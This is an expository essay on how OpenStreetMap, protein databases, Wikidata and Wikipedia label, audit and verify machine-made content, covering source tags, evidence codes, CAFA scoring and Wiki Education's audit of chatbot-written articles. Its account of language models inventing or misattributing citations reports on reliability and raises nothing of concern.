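Mappers have disagreed for years about what counts as an automated edit. Olbricht (2017), in *Follow up on last summer discussion*, a message to an OpenStreetMap mailing list, reported that there was no consensus and gave French building data as a grey case. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Automated edits* page defines such edits as having "no or very limited human oversight", but the definition doesn't specify how little oversight is "very limited".

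### Twenty million tagged buildings

The best evidence that tagging can work comes from Fila, Štampach and Herfort's *AI-generated buildings in OpenStreetMap* (2025). They searched the full edit history for buildings with the source tags that data providers recommend, such as the one for Microsoft's outlines. They compared these buildings with the rest of the map by country and over time, and concluded that the tags were effective for identifying machine-made buildings.

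According to Frančula's review of the study, 20,267,542 buildings had such a tag on 1 January 2024, or 3.45% of the roughly 587 million on the map. More than ten million were in the United States, which together with Nigeria, Algeria, India and Kenya had over 75% of the total. Microsoft's 2022 global dataset, by comparison, offered 856 million outlines. Many of those buildings were already on the map, which explains part of the gap, but accepting outlines one by one also seems to let in far less data than a bulk import would.

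The distribution only partly supports the claim that machines fill gaps. Half of the machine-made buildings are in a rich country with many mappers. But *New Paper “AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap”*, a summary from HeiGIT, the Heidelberg research institute where Herfort works, reports that AI-assisted mapping had no relationship to a country's Human Development Index or the size of its mapping community. Ordinary mapping depends more strongly on both. Machine-made buildings were also more common in countries with larger populations and higher death rates from natural disasters, where a better map could help most.

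In most countries, mappers modified machine-made buildings less often than other buildings. HeiGIT compares this to humanitarian mapping, in which volunteers draw a large area during a crisis and few return to update it. The 2023 slides contain worldwide figures, which measure something slightly different:

| Period | Machine-made share of buildings created | Machine-made share of buildings edited |
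|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 12% | 3.2% |
| 2023, to June | 14.8% | 4.2% |

To judge whether mappers neglect machine-made buildings, it is better to compare those buildings' share of edits with their share of all buildings on the map than to compare the columns. Their share of all buildings was 3.45% at the start of 2024, so by 2023 mappers worldwide were editing them at least roughly in proportion to their number. The finding for most countries can still be right if mappers in a few countries edited them heavily. In the part of Nigeria that Fila and colleagues examined closely, mappers had modified 82% of Microsoft's buildings.

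Frančula takes the Nigerian figure as a sign that contributors check machine-made shapes. It does show that most of the outlines there were changed after the model drew them. A low rate of modification is harder to interpret, because an unchanged outline may be correct or may never have been checked.

Fila and colleagues chose the Nigerian area because they had reference data for it, which let them test the buildings' quality. Where Microsoft's data showed a building, there generally was one, but a significant number of real buildings were missing. One location can't establish how often this happens elsewhere, and HeiGIT notes that coverage varies by region. Users can tell from a source tag that a model drew a building, but a building the model missed has no object to tag. A planner who estimates a town's population by counting roofs could therefore get too low a number even if every tag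 were correct.

Tags also identify only the machine-made buildings that have them. If a mapper deletes the tag, or uploads an unknown model's output without one, those buildings are counted in the ordinary 96.55%. Mappers have less reason than Wikipedia editors to hide the origin, since the tag doesn't expose a building to deletion, but nobody knows how many machine-made buildings are untagged.

The problem is already serious for roads. In 2023 Fila and colleagues identified AI-assisted roads by hashtags and mentions of Rapid. These roads made up 15.1% of the length of new roads in 2022 and 7.7% in 2023 up to June. The share may have fallen because mappers added fewer machine-traced roads, or because they stopped using the hashtags. The 2025 study left roads out because it had no reliable way to identify the AI-assisted ones.

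### Arguments over a standard tag

Many mappers therefore want a standard way to mark machine-made data. Andorful, Herfort and colleagues (2025) analysed community discussions and found tension over tagging, the loss of local context and the influence of companies. A summary of their talk at State of the Map Europe's *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping* (2025) describes calls for either a standard tag or an indicator on the changeset. Contributors repeatedly warned against treating machine-made features as authoritative, because OpenStreetMap's ideal is that somebody has checked the map against the ground.

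A standard tag would help identify data from smaller producers. HeiGIT's *New Paper “Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping”* points out that universities and private laboratories now build their own models, and that mappers may import the results bit by bit or in medium-sized batches without declaring where they came from. Searching for Microsoft's tag won't find these features. A standard tag would also help when mappers do name the company. People drew Microsoft's first American building dataset, released in March 2017, by hand from aerial photographs, while a computer generated the one from June 2018, so listing only "Microsoft" as the source doesn't show whether the data was machine-made.

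Mappers also want to warn each other about unchecked AI data. At a webinar held by the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team in July 2023, participants said people often treated AI predictions as the truth when the predictions still needed checking. Some thought the AI data was often less accurate than the work of inexperienced mappers. With a visible tag, the next person to edit the area would know which outlines to check first. People who train or test AI systems on the map could also use the tag to exclude machine-made features.

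Supporters of tagging still have to choose where to put the tag. A changeset tag avoids leaving out-of-date tags on objects, but it is missing from ordinary downloads and can't separate machine-traced features from hand-drawn ones in a mixed upload. An object tag appears in downloads and can mark individual features, but it may still name a model long after people have redrawn the object. Using both would cover more cases. In the forum discussion about edit histories, mappers also suggested that editing programs could use changeset tags to record which objects a split had produced, which would need no change to the database.

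Other mappers would rather keep AI output out of OpenStreetMap altogether. In the forum discussion *AI-Assisted Tagging in OpenStreetMap*, one reply to the proposal pointed out that people could already run such a tool themselves and had no need to save its output in OpenStreetMap. This argument is even stronger for buildings, because Microsoft's dataset is public, and a user can lay it over the map and still know which outlines came from the model. But keeping the buildings in a separate file would leave mappers' corrections off the shared map, including the changes they made to 82% of Microsoft's buildings in the Nigerian area.

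By September 2026 the community had not settled on a method for tagging machine-made data. Tockner's *Measuring the Impact of AI Adoption on the Sustainability of OpenStreetMap* describes a master's thesis that has to approximate the share of AI-assisted mapping from the large Microsoft and Google datasets, a few specific tags and the use of Rapid. Waiting makes machine-traced roads harder to identify, because programs that try to recognise them afterwards lose accuracy once people have edited the roads.

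### Checking shapes before upload

A tag records the source of a building's data but doesn't improve the data. In *Addressing GeoAI Governance*, Niroshan and Carswell (2026) propose checking machine-made buildings automatically before they enter the map. They note that the code of conduct sets out what people should do but has no rules that a computer can enforce as data arrives. Existing tools such as the OpenStreetMap Changeset Analyzer, which Seto (2026) studied, flag suspicious edits for people to examine, but only after mappers have uploaded them.

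Niroshan and Carswell's prototype, the GeoAI-Gatekeeper, checks the geometry of each building outline against thresholds derived from data. It doesn't need a correct map for comparison, so it could work where none exists. The program automatically accepts outlines that meet the thresholds, sends doubtful ones to a person through a web map, and rejects the rest. In a test in Dublin, it automatically accepted 93.6% of the buildings and cut human review work by a factor of 14.

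Those figures measure how much work the check saves, not how many of the accepted buildings exist. A nonexistent building could pass if its outline is regular, as when a model mistakes a parked lorry for a shed or traces a house that has since been demolished. The check also does not cover tags, which Niroshan and Carswell leave to people. The thresholds fit one city and would need testing on round houses and dense informal settlements, where models have more trouble.

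Under current practice, a person is supposed to look at every machine-made building. With the Gatekeeper, more than nine in ten could be added without anyone having to look at them. The code of conduct would class this as automated editing, so whoever ran the system would first need the community's approval. But the record could become more accurate, because a changeset tagged mechanical=yes would not imply a human review that never took place.

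### What the source tag leaves out

The tag source=microsoft/BuildingFootprints is the same whether the mapper accepted the building without checking it, compared it with a recent photograph or lives next door to it. HeiGIT's *AI-assisted mapping* says it is still unclear whether people improve suggested features or approve them out of trust, so its researchers have begun to study what mappers do with them.

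Comparing an outline with the photograph the model used can catch a misplaced corner or a lorry traced as a building. It can't reveal that the building has since been demolished, or that the large roof belongs to a school. Finding that out requires a visit or a newer source. Mappers who visit can put source=survey on their changeset, but only if they have something to upload. If the building matches the model's outline, they have nothing to correct, so the object keeps the tag and history it had before the visit.

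## Recording the evidence behind each statement in biological databases and Wikidata

A source tag in OpenStreetMap covers a whole building or road, but in some biological databases each statement about a protein can carry its own code for the kind of evidence behind it. A user can then tell a laboratory result from a program's prediction even when both appear on the same page.

Biologists need the distinction because they can read a protein's sequence, the order of its building blocks, much faster than they can find out what the protein does. Experiments have covered only a tiny fraction of known sequences. Programs describe most of the rest, usually by copying the description of a similar protein.

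### Reviewed and unreviewed proteins

UniProt, a free database run by institutes in Britain, Switzerland and the United States, is a standard reference for protein sequences. It has two sections (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*). In Swiss-Prot, the reviewed section, professional biocurators read the scientific literature and write or evaluate each entry's content. Automated systems annotate the entries in TrEMBL, the unreviewed section.

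Swiss-Prot, the section of UniProt that curators review, had 576,073 entries on 4 November 2026 (UniProt, 2026). TrEMBL, the other section, had 202,556,314 in January, according to release notes copied by Japan's DNA database, DDBJ (2026). UniProt has been cutting TrEMBL to reduce duplication, and Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) counted about 141 million entries that it planned to keep across the two sections. On that figure, curators have reviewed about one entry in 245.

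Evidence labels help decide which entries UniProt keeps and which it removes. UniProt (2025) announced that it would keep unreviewed entries that fall outside its chosen reference genomes if they had experimental annotations or other important data, such as a 3D structure. The sequences it removes stay in an archive but no longer appear in ordinary searches.

A "reviewed" entry in Swiss-Prot may describe a protein that no one has tested in a laboratory, because curators also include computer predictions after evaluating them. For 66.9% of entries, even the protein's existence is inferred from its similarity to other proteins, and only 21.2% have direct evidence of the protein itself. A user who wants only experimental results therefore has to check individual statements.

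### Codes for kinds of evidence

Many of those statements use the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes and their products do. A Gene Ontology annotation links one gene product to one term, such as a chemical activity or a location in the cell, and includes an evidence code. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* lists the codes. A curator uses IDA, "Inferred from Direct Assay", if a paper reports an experiment that shows the function directly. ISS means the annotation is based on similarity to another sequence. IEA marks an electronic annotation that no person has reviewed, although people have usually assessed the method that produced it. Users generally can't trace an IEA annotation to an experiment.

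UniProt also attaches evidence to other kinds of statement. *bioreason pro v2*, a dataset drawn from UniProt, includes an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that breaks down NAD+, a molecule found in all cells. The reaction is tagged "ECO:0000269|PubMed:36048923", which gives the code for experimental evidence and the paper's PubMed number. The table compares that statement with an invented example of one a program might add to the same entry.

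| Statement about the enzyme | Evidence | What a user can trace it to |
|---|---|---|
| It converts NAD+ into 2'cADPR and nicotinamide | Experiment (ECO:0000269) | The paper that reports the experiment |
| It takes part in signalling within the cell (invented) | Electronic annotation (IEA) | The sequence pattern it matched and the rule linking that pattern to the term |

Two annotations based on the same reasoning can carry different evidence codes. Gene Ontology curators build family trees of related proteins and mark where a function appeared or disappeared during evolution. For the 144 organisms in these trees, the resulting annotations carry the code IBA and count as reviewed. When a program applies the trees to other genomes, its annotations get the code IEA (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*).

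Evidence codes show users how uneven the evidence is. The Gene Ontology has more than 108,000 annotations for RNA molecules that do not code for proteins. About 13,000 rest on direct experiments, another 5,000 rest on other evidence that curators reviewed, and programs inferred the remaining 90,000. But the wiki version of Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* warns that the codes do not measure quality. A careful inference from a close relative may be more accurate than an annotation based on an experiment that a curator misread.

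### How wrong annotations spread

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured the effects of databases copying descriptions without recording their sources. They chose 37 enzyme families studied thoroughly enough that researchers knew which building blocks each enzyme needs to work, then collected 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to those families' functions.

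Schnoes and colleagues put each sequence through four checks and counted its annotation as wrong if the sequence failed any of them. The sequence had to match the pattern of the broad superfamily and then that of the particular family, contain the building blocks needed for the reaction, and score above a similarity threshold set for that family.

Swiss-Prot had almost no errors in most families. In TrEMBL, GenBank NR (an American archive) and KEGG (a database of metabolic pathways), average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63% depending on the superfamily. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the annotations in at least one database were wrong. Almost none of the sequences submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 had a wrong annotation, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005.

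The checks seem reliable. Published experiments contradicted only six of the 1,155 errors they found in GenBank NR and Swiss-Prot, and laboratories that later tested 27 of the proteins confirmed the classification of 26. However, the error rates do not apply to proteins in general, because Schnoes and colleagues deliberately studied superfamilies whose members look alike but catalyse different reactions. Copying an annotation from a close relative is especially risky in these superfamilies.

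One protein labelled as mandelate racemase turned out to fit a different enzyme family, and eleven very similar sequences had the same wrong label. Other early errors were also often followed by clusters of similar proteins with the same error. This pattern suggests copying, but Schnoes and colleagues could not prove it because the GenBank NR records did not show how the annotations were made. For the same reason, nobody can reliably find the copies when the original is corrected. When the researchers rechecked 111 of the wrong annotations, only three had been corrected.

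Copying can also turn a correct label into a wrong one. The name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" originally described a structural unit shared by many enzymes. Databases attached it to individual proteins without naming the source, so it seemed to describe an enzyme that performs both reactions, which no enzyme in that superfamily does.

Schnoes and colleagues recommended evidence codes because words such as "predicted" and "likely" have no fixed meaning that a computer can filter on. Their study does not show how much codes reduce errors. Swiss-Prot did well because curators checked its entries and because it favours well-studied proteins. Even so, it listed a soybean protein as one enzyme when an experiment had shown it to be another. People can also misread a precise code. *ENZYMAP* reports that KEGG wrongly assigned 58 of 135 *E. coli* genes to particular reactions by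 misreading incomplete enzyme numbers, which specify only a general type of reaction.

Later laboratory work suggests that the problem persisted. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) reports tests of 122 proteins chosen to represent a single class of enzymes. Some lacked their annotated activity, and the researchers confirmed four other activities among the proteins. From sequence similarity and structure, they inferred that at least 78% of the class may be wrongly annotated. This figure is extrapolated from the tests and covers one little-studied class, but it doesn't depend on older annotations being right.

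### Scoring programs against later experiments

If a program is trained on wrong annotations and then tested against the same annotations, the errors it repeats count as correct. The Critical Assessment of Function Annotation (CAFA), a contest held about every three years since 2010, uses evidence codes and a deadline to avoid this.

The organisers publish a large set of protein sequences, and competitors submit the Gene Ontology terms that their programs predict for each. After the deadline, the organisers wait while curators add new annotations to the databases as part of their normal work. The wait is typically four to six months, according to Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *LAFA*. The organisers then score the predictions only on proteins that have gained annotations with experimental codes since the deadline.

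Suppose a program gave a protein the wrong function in 2024 and a competitor's model learned to predict the same function. An electronic annotation added after the deadline might repeat the mistake, but it would not count as a correct answer. Separately, the delay ensures that models cannot have memorised the annotations they are tested on, because those were not yet in the database.

The organisers calculate each program's precision (the share of its predicted terms that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct terms that it predicted). They combine these into F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a program predicts ten terms, of which six are correct, and misses six other correct terms, its precision is 0.6, its recall 0.5 and its F1 about 0.55. Programs attach a confidence score to each prediction, and the organisers report F1 at the confidence cut-off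 where it is highest.

A prediction counts as wrong if no experiment has confirmed it by the scoring date, so a short wait penalises programs for true predictions that laboratories have not yet confirmed. Phan and colleagues, who include CAFA organisers, have built a server that reruns the evaluation with each new data release, about every eight weeks. Competitors submit their programs in sealed packages with no internet access, so they can't look up answers that appeared after the cut-off.

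In March 2026, developers on the software project PROTEA ran several existing tools on a test with an earlier cut-off date. The tools used up-to-date databases, and in one category Pannzer2 matched 4,339 of the 6,953 correct answers (62.4%). The developers report these matches as leakage, which probably overstates the leakage because a good program would have predicted some of the answers without seeing them.

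The delay has another weakness because, as Aleksander and colleagues note, curators also add annotations from older papers that nobody had processed before. Such an annotation is new to the database, but a language model may have been trained on the paper years earlier. For *Advances in protein function prediction from the fifth CAFA challenge*, the organisers therefore also evaluated programs on a strict set of unpublished annotations.

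Evidence codes also let researchers test the unreviewed records. One of the simple methods on Phan and colleagues' server treats every non-experimental annotation as a prediction and scores it against later experiments. Wikipedia's page histories would not allow such a test.

### Language models in the protein databases

UniProt accepts descriptions written by a language model, but only in its unreviewed section. ProtNLM, a model from Google Research, generates a protein's name from its sequence. By 2024 UniProt had used it to name more than 28 million proteins previously listed as "uncharacterized". Users can trace each piece of information in an entry to a paper, a rule or the algorithm that generated it, according to *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*.

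Google's researchers trained ProtNLM on names from both Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, after removing or tidying unsuitable ones, so the model learned partly from names that other programs had assigned. Andreea Gane, one of the researchers, said in UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022) that such models can produce plausible but incorrect names. UniProt most needs the model for proteins about which little is known, and Gane said that even people struggle to judge names for these.

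InterPro, a database that sorts proteins into families, labels its machine-written text more visibly. Its staff gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the relevant text from Swiss-Prot and asked it to summarise what each family does. They also let the model use its own knowledge, so a summary may include claims that no Swiss-Prot entry supports. They generated 3,887 entries this way between two releases in 2024, according to Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *InterPro*. The website marks these entries as AI-generated and unreviewed, and links to documentation that names the model and shows an example of its input.

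If a curator approves an InterPro entry, a later release shows it as reviewed. In one example, the "AI" label stayed beside the text even though a curator had rewritten the description and added a supporting paper. InterPro therefore records who wrote an entry separately from whether a person checked it, which OpenStreetMap's source tag can't do.

The Gene Ontology is stricter. It leaves out the function predictions of CAFA's newer AI tools because, according to Aleksander and colleagues, the predictions are not yet precise enough. It has accepted electronic annotations from simpler methods for years, so it objects to the error rate, not to machine authorship. Its curators also took part in a trial in which language models wrote definitions for new terms. Some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. The project has since deployed an AI agent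 to research and draft terms, with software that checks the changes. It was still evaluating the agent in late 2025.

### What the labels cost

Recording an evidence code takes little effort if the person or program making the statement adds it at once. Most of the effort goes into justifying a strong code, which requires a curator to find the right paper, understand the experiment, identify the exact gene or protein and choose a term that does not go beyond the result.

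In three years, curators added experimental annotations from about 15,000 papers to the Gene Ontology, bringing the total to 1,135,364 annotations from more than 185,000 papers in July 2025. Swiss-Prot grew by 1,446 entries between late January and early November 2026. At that rate, curators would need more than 70,000 years to review the entries that UniProt planned to keep. They aren't trying to review them all, and they spend much of their time on entries they already have, but most proteins will keep their electronic labels because there are far more entries than curators can review.

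Curators can annotate more proteins by writing rules that programs apply to similar proteins. By 2024, UniProt had linked about 12,500 curated chemical reactions to 28 million protein records, though fewer than 232,000 of those records were reviewed. A mistake in a rule can spread to many records, but the rule is listed in each record, so UniProt can find and correct them together.

Curators also have to maintain the labels. When the Gene Ontology retired a group of vague terms for proteins that bind to histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around, curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand. InterPro turned to GPT-4 partly because it had too few curators to write descriptions for new protein families.

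### Wikidata's references and qualifiers

Volunteers do similar work on Wikidata, without a professional curator for each entry. A Wikidata statement links an item to a value through a property. For example, the property "population" might link a town to the number 4,200. Editors can add qualifiers, which narrow the statement, and references, which support it. One qualifier might give the date of the count and another the method, such as a census or an estimate. The reference might name the statistical office's publication.

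Wikidata also has a property called "based on heuristic" for values that someone inferred by a rule. Editors normally put it in the reference, in place of a source. If a program guesses a person's gender from a first name, the reference can name that rule, much as IEA marks an electronic annotation. An editor could name a language model in the same way, but the software doesn't require a statement to have a reference.

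A reference may not provide independent support either. Many Wikidata references name only the Wikipedia edition from which a bot imported the value. This helps editors trace a mistake, but the Wikipedia article may have no source for the value. Some Wikipedia articles also display values taken from Wikidata, so the two projects can cite each other. A count of statements with references will therefore overstate how many have an independent source, unless it excludes these imports.

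### What would carry over to prose

These systems work because each label belongs to one small statement, but a sentence in an encyclopedia often contains several. For example, "The bridge opened in 1911 and replaced a ferry" contains at least two claims, and a source may support only the date. An editor would need to label each claim separately, and the next copyeditor might merge, split or move them. The tables of basic facts beside many Wikipedia articles would be easier to label, because rewriting the article's text doesn't change a date or population figure in the table.

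Wikipedia could also adopt a default label like IEA. A new claim would count as unreviewed until an editor recorded finding it in the source, and that record would remain even if the check didn't change the text. But most of the encyclopedia would start out as unreviewed, including passages that people have checked many times, and volunteers would have to repeat those checks to mark the passages as reviewed.

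Volunteers might also record checks they had not made. UniProt guards against this by requiring outside researchers to submit papers and annotations under an ID that links to their professional record, and a UniProt curator reviews each submission before publication. Researchers had made 3,967 submissions this way by 2024. Many Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms and nobody is paid to approve their work, so Wikipedia could not copy this arrangement without changing who may edit.

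Schnoes and colleagues advised annotators to be only as specific as the evidence allows, which requires no new labels or staff. In about 85% of the errors they classified in GenBank NR, the annotation was too specific, naming an exact reaction when the evidence only supported placing the protein in a broad group. Similarly, a Wikipedia editor whose source says only that a bridge dates from before the First World War can write that instead of giving the date as 1911.

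## The case for checking claims and ignoring who wrote them

Editors who follow a rule about authorship can remove a correct sentence because a machine wrote it and keep a wrong one because a person did. They could instead check whether the cited source supports each sentence, regardless of who wrote it. On this view, a chatbot's involvement is at most a reason to check a passage sooner.

Wiki Education, which brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, comes closest to checking claims regardless of who wrote them. It runs an AI detector on its participants' edits but does not treat the result as proof. In 2025 it let flagged text back into articles if the student's professor could vouch for its accuracy and find each fact in its cited source.

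Such a rule works even when nobody knows a passage's origin. Its weakness is the work involved, because somebody has to open the sources.

### Invented sources and misused ones

A citation can fail because its source does not exist or does not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) draws this distinction and cites an early test in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18%.

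A reader can expose an invented source without understanding the subject. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which deals with computing dissertations, recommends checking whether the web address or DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) works, whether the title and authors match, and whether scholarly indexes list the same details. The first two checks take little effort even for a whole bibliography. A person still has to make the final judgment, because indexes miss some real publications. Language models are worse at spotting fake citations than early tests suggested. In one benchmark, GPT-5.2's F1 score fell from 96% on generated examples to 33% on real cases.

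A real source passes all of these checks. The reader then has to find the text, which may be a library book, and look for the claim in it. A single sentence is enough to show that the source supports the claim, but the reader may have to go through the whole source to show that it doesn't.

Such errors look ordinary on the page. Wikipedia's article on the video game *Terraria*, which was the featured article for 8 October 2025, gave sales of over 64 million copies and cited two real web pages about game sales. One reported that a different game, *The Witcher 3*, had sold 60 million. The other was a list of best-selling games that did not support the figure either. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that a language model found the mismatch. The finding did not settle whether *Terraria* had sold 64 million copies.

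People often don't check citations carefully. In a survey of researchers described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 87% said they always verify citations supplied by an AI, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them. Among reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly.

### Wiki Education's audit

In 2025 Sage Ross ran all 3,078 new articles from Wiki Education's programmes since 2022 through an AI detector called Pangram. It flagged 178 of them, or about 6%, none of which predated ChatGPT's release. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, about half of the organisation's staff then spent a month that summer checking the flagged articles.

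They expected invented sources, but only 7% of the 178 flagged articles, about a dozen, had any. The rest cited real, relevant publications. However, more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that they contained a plausible sentence whose cited source did not include the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

Most of the edits that staff reverted had looked acceptable at a glance. Repairing the articles probably took far more time than writing them. Staff moved recent work back to draft pages, cut some articles to stubs and proposed others for deletion. Other editors then cancelled several of the deletions, though Wiki Education considered those articles entirely made up.

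The two main findings differ in strength. If one unsupported sentence is enough to fail an article, many careful human writers would fail too. Suppose an article has 20 cited sentences and each has a 10% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are supported is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so about 88% of such articles would fail. A failure rate of two-thirds is therefore unremarkable by itself. The finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the articles is much harder to explain by ordinary carelessness.

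But Wiki Education did not audit a comparable sample of unflagged articles, so nobody knows how often students who wrote their own text in the same courses misused their sources, or how much worse the flagged articles were. The reviewers also knew that the detector had flagged everything they read, which may have made them stricter. An audit that mixed flagged and unflagged articles from the same terms, without reviewers knowing which were which, would measure the difference. Judging by the work in 2025, checking another 178 articles would take half the staff another month, though a smaller sample might be enough.

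### How often people misuse sources

Other studies give a rough idea of the errors in ordinary Wikipedia text. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) split the sentences of 1,485 biographies into single claims. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare each cited claim in the body of an article with the cited sources it could read online. About 27% of the claims had no support in those sources, a figure that is about 30% in the version of the paper published in July 2026.

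Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested WikiCrow, a system built by their non-profit research laboratory, FutureHouse, that searches scientific papers and writes encyclopedia articles about human genes from what it finds. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, they compared 240 WikiCrow articles with Wikipedia's human-written articles on the same genes. Human experts graded 375 statements drawn from the two sets without knowing which set each came from. They found that 24.9% of Wikipedia's statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 13.5% of WikiCrow's, and that 13.6% of Wikipedia's statements had no citation, compared with 3.5% of WikiCrow's.

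Two smaller samples come from people building tools to check citations. The table sets them beside the larger studies.

| Source | Text examined | Judge | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walden and colleagues | Claims in biographies, online sources only | GPT-4o-mini | 27–30% |
| Skarlinski and colleagues | Statements in gene articles | Experts, blind | 24.9% |
| Wikimedia Phabricator | 51 claims from editors with under ten edits | One researcher | About 25%, and another 25% supported only in part |
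| Alaexis | References checked while testing a tool | One volunteer | 2–5% |

The figures for new editors come from *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a work log on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia projects' task tracker. Those editors added the claims in December 2025, so some of them may have used chatbots. The lowest estimate comes from Alaexis's *AI Source Verification*, a page about a volunteer's checking tool.

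Much of the spread comes from differences in what they counted. Alaexis counted genuine accuracy problems that remained after manual review. Walden and colleagues counted any sentence fragment they could not find in a readable source, even if another footnote in the same paragraph covered it or the article relied on a printed book, so their figure probably overstates actual error. The Wikimedia researcher thought the volunteer's rate was closer to that of Wikipedia as a whole.

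Scholars make similar mistakes. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites Mogull's 2017 review of 15 studies, in which 14.5% of the citations examined misrepresented their sources, mostly in major ways.

Whichever estimate is right, people misuse sources often enough that human authorship doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the WikiCrow comparison, a ban on machine text would even have kept out the more accurate set of articles. That comparison is limited, because FutureHouse tested its own system, on one kind of article, against Wikipedia pages of uneven length. Skarlinski and colleagues also expected a language model without such a search system to invent claims in these articles. The label "machine-written" alone is therefore a poor guide to how many claims will hold up, since it covers both programs that write from papers they have just retrieved and chatbots that write first and add footnotes afterwards.

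### Quoting the passage

By 2026 Wiki Education had a procedure based on the audit's lesson. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the contributor to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph that the claim summarises. If the contributor can do this, the text may go back in. Otherwise staff ask them to leave it out. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the detector is used only to pick out text that needs closer examination.

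The contributor now does the slow work of finding a supporting quotation. A reviewer can search the source for those exact words in a minute, then judge whether they support the sentence. If a chatbot invented the quotation, the search would expose it. If editors also put the quotation in the footnote, which Wikipedia's citation templates allow, later readers could see the evidence. This would be a simple way to record verification, which usually leaves no trace in Wikipedia's records.

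The procedure is in tension with English Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline, which prohibits machine-written article text even when its sources support it. Wiki Education avoids a direct conflict because it never determines who wrote the returned passage. It also tells participants never to paste chatbot output, so in practice it both restricts authorship and checks the claims.

Flagged text became less common after these interventions began in the second half of 2025. Based on the earlier trend, Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add machine-written text to live articles that autumn, but the detector flagged 5%. The share of students' contributions that it flagged, including drafts and exercises, fell from a peak in the spring of 2025 to just above 10%.

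The fall in flagged text suggests that training and quick warnings persuade many students to stop pasting, or at least to stop pasting text that Pangram recognises. Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much machine text the detector misses. The fall also does not show that students' citations improved, since a student who stops using a chatbot can still misread a book. Wiki Education's new exercises address citations more directly. In one, students take a passage that an earlier participant added and Pangram flagged, read the cited source and try to find the claims in it. In another, they check the citations in a classmate's work.

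### Programs that read the sources

Wiki Education's procedure works because the organization has staff and a group of students who have to take part. Volunteers would need help from software to check citations across all of Wikipedia.

Wikimedia Phabricator describes how such a program works. It first isolates the claim, taking either the sentence with the footnote or the text since the previous footnote. It then downloads the web page cited in the footnote and strips out menus and legal notices. Finally, it passes the claim and the source text to a language model, which judges whether the source supports the claim fully, partly or not at all and explains its answer.

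The program could give no verdict on almost half of the newly added citations in the researcher's sample because it never got as far as the comparison. About 10% of the citations had no web address or no clear claim. About 25% of the sites blocked automated downloads, and roughly another 10% returned a page without the needed text, for instance because of a paywall. More sites may block such programs in future.

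Deciding what counts as support is also difficult. The first 50 claims in the sample had 4.5 components on average. One claim was that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. A source might confirm the signing but omit the year, or give the year but not mention that such deals were new for grunge bands. Many editors would accept either source and rely on others for the rest. A program that requires support for every component will flag sentences that editors consider well sourced. When the researcher tested gpt-oss-20B, a mid-sized open model, on 37 hand-labelled claims, it identified the unsupported ones well but was too strict about the supported ones. Two of its mistakes arose because the downloaded text lacked a publication date.

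An earlier system, SIDE, flagged doubtful citations and also searched the web for better ones, pointing to the passage that supported the claim. Meta presented it as a way to spare editors from sifting through thousands of sound citations. In a 2023 test on featured articles, nearly 50% of its first choices were sources that the articles already cited. When Wikipedia users compared its suggestions with existing citations, 21% preferred SIDE's, 10% preferred the existing ones and 39% had no preference, according to Scientific American. These results show that its suggestions were often as good as the existing citations, but they don't measure how many bad citations it missed.

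Alaexis, a volunteer, reports that a tool editors can run on one reference at a time detects about 70% of citations that fail to support their claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. Claude did best in Alaexis's tests, and open-source models did somewhat worse, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*.

Even at those rates, most of the tool's warnings are false because most citations are sound. If 40 of 1,000 references are bad, a rate within the volunteer's range of 2–5%, the tool catches 28 of them. If it also wrongly flags 15% of the 960 good ones, that adds 144 false warnings, and only about one warning in six is right. An editor who uses it on ordinary articles will spend most of the time checking citations that have nothing wrong with them.

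This arithmetic is also a reason not to ignore authorship completely. Suppose half of the 1,000 references were bad, as could easily be true of the text that Wiki Education audited. If the same tool were equally accurate on that text, it would catch 350 bad references and wrongly flag 75 good ones, so more than four in five of its warnings would be right. An editor with limited time would therefore find far more errors by starting with passages that look machine-written, even if every claim must eventually meet the same standard.

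Claims can also be checked against the rest of Wikipedia. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built CLAIRE, a system that finds claims in different parts of the encyclopedia that contradict each other and shows them to an editor with the surrounding evidence. Experienced editors who used it found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time. It doesn't require access to the cited source, so it can help with claims that cite books and paywalled articles, but only if another Wikipedia article contains a conflicting statement.

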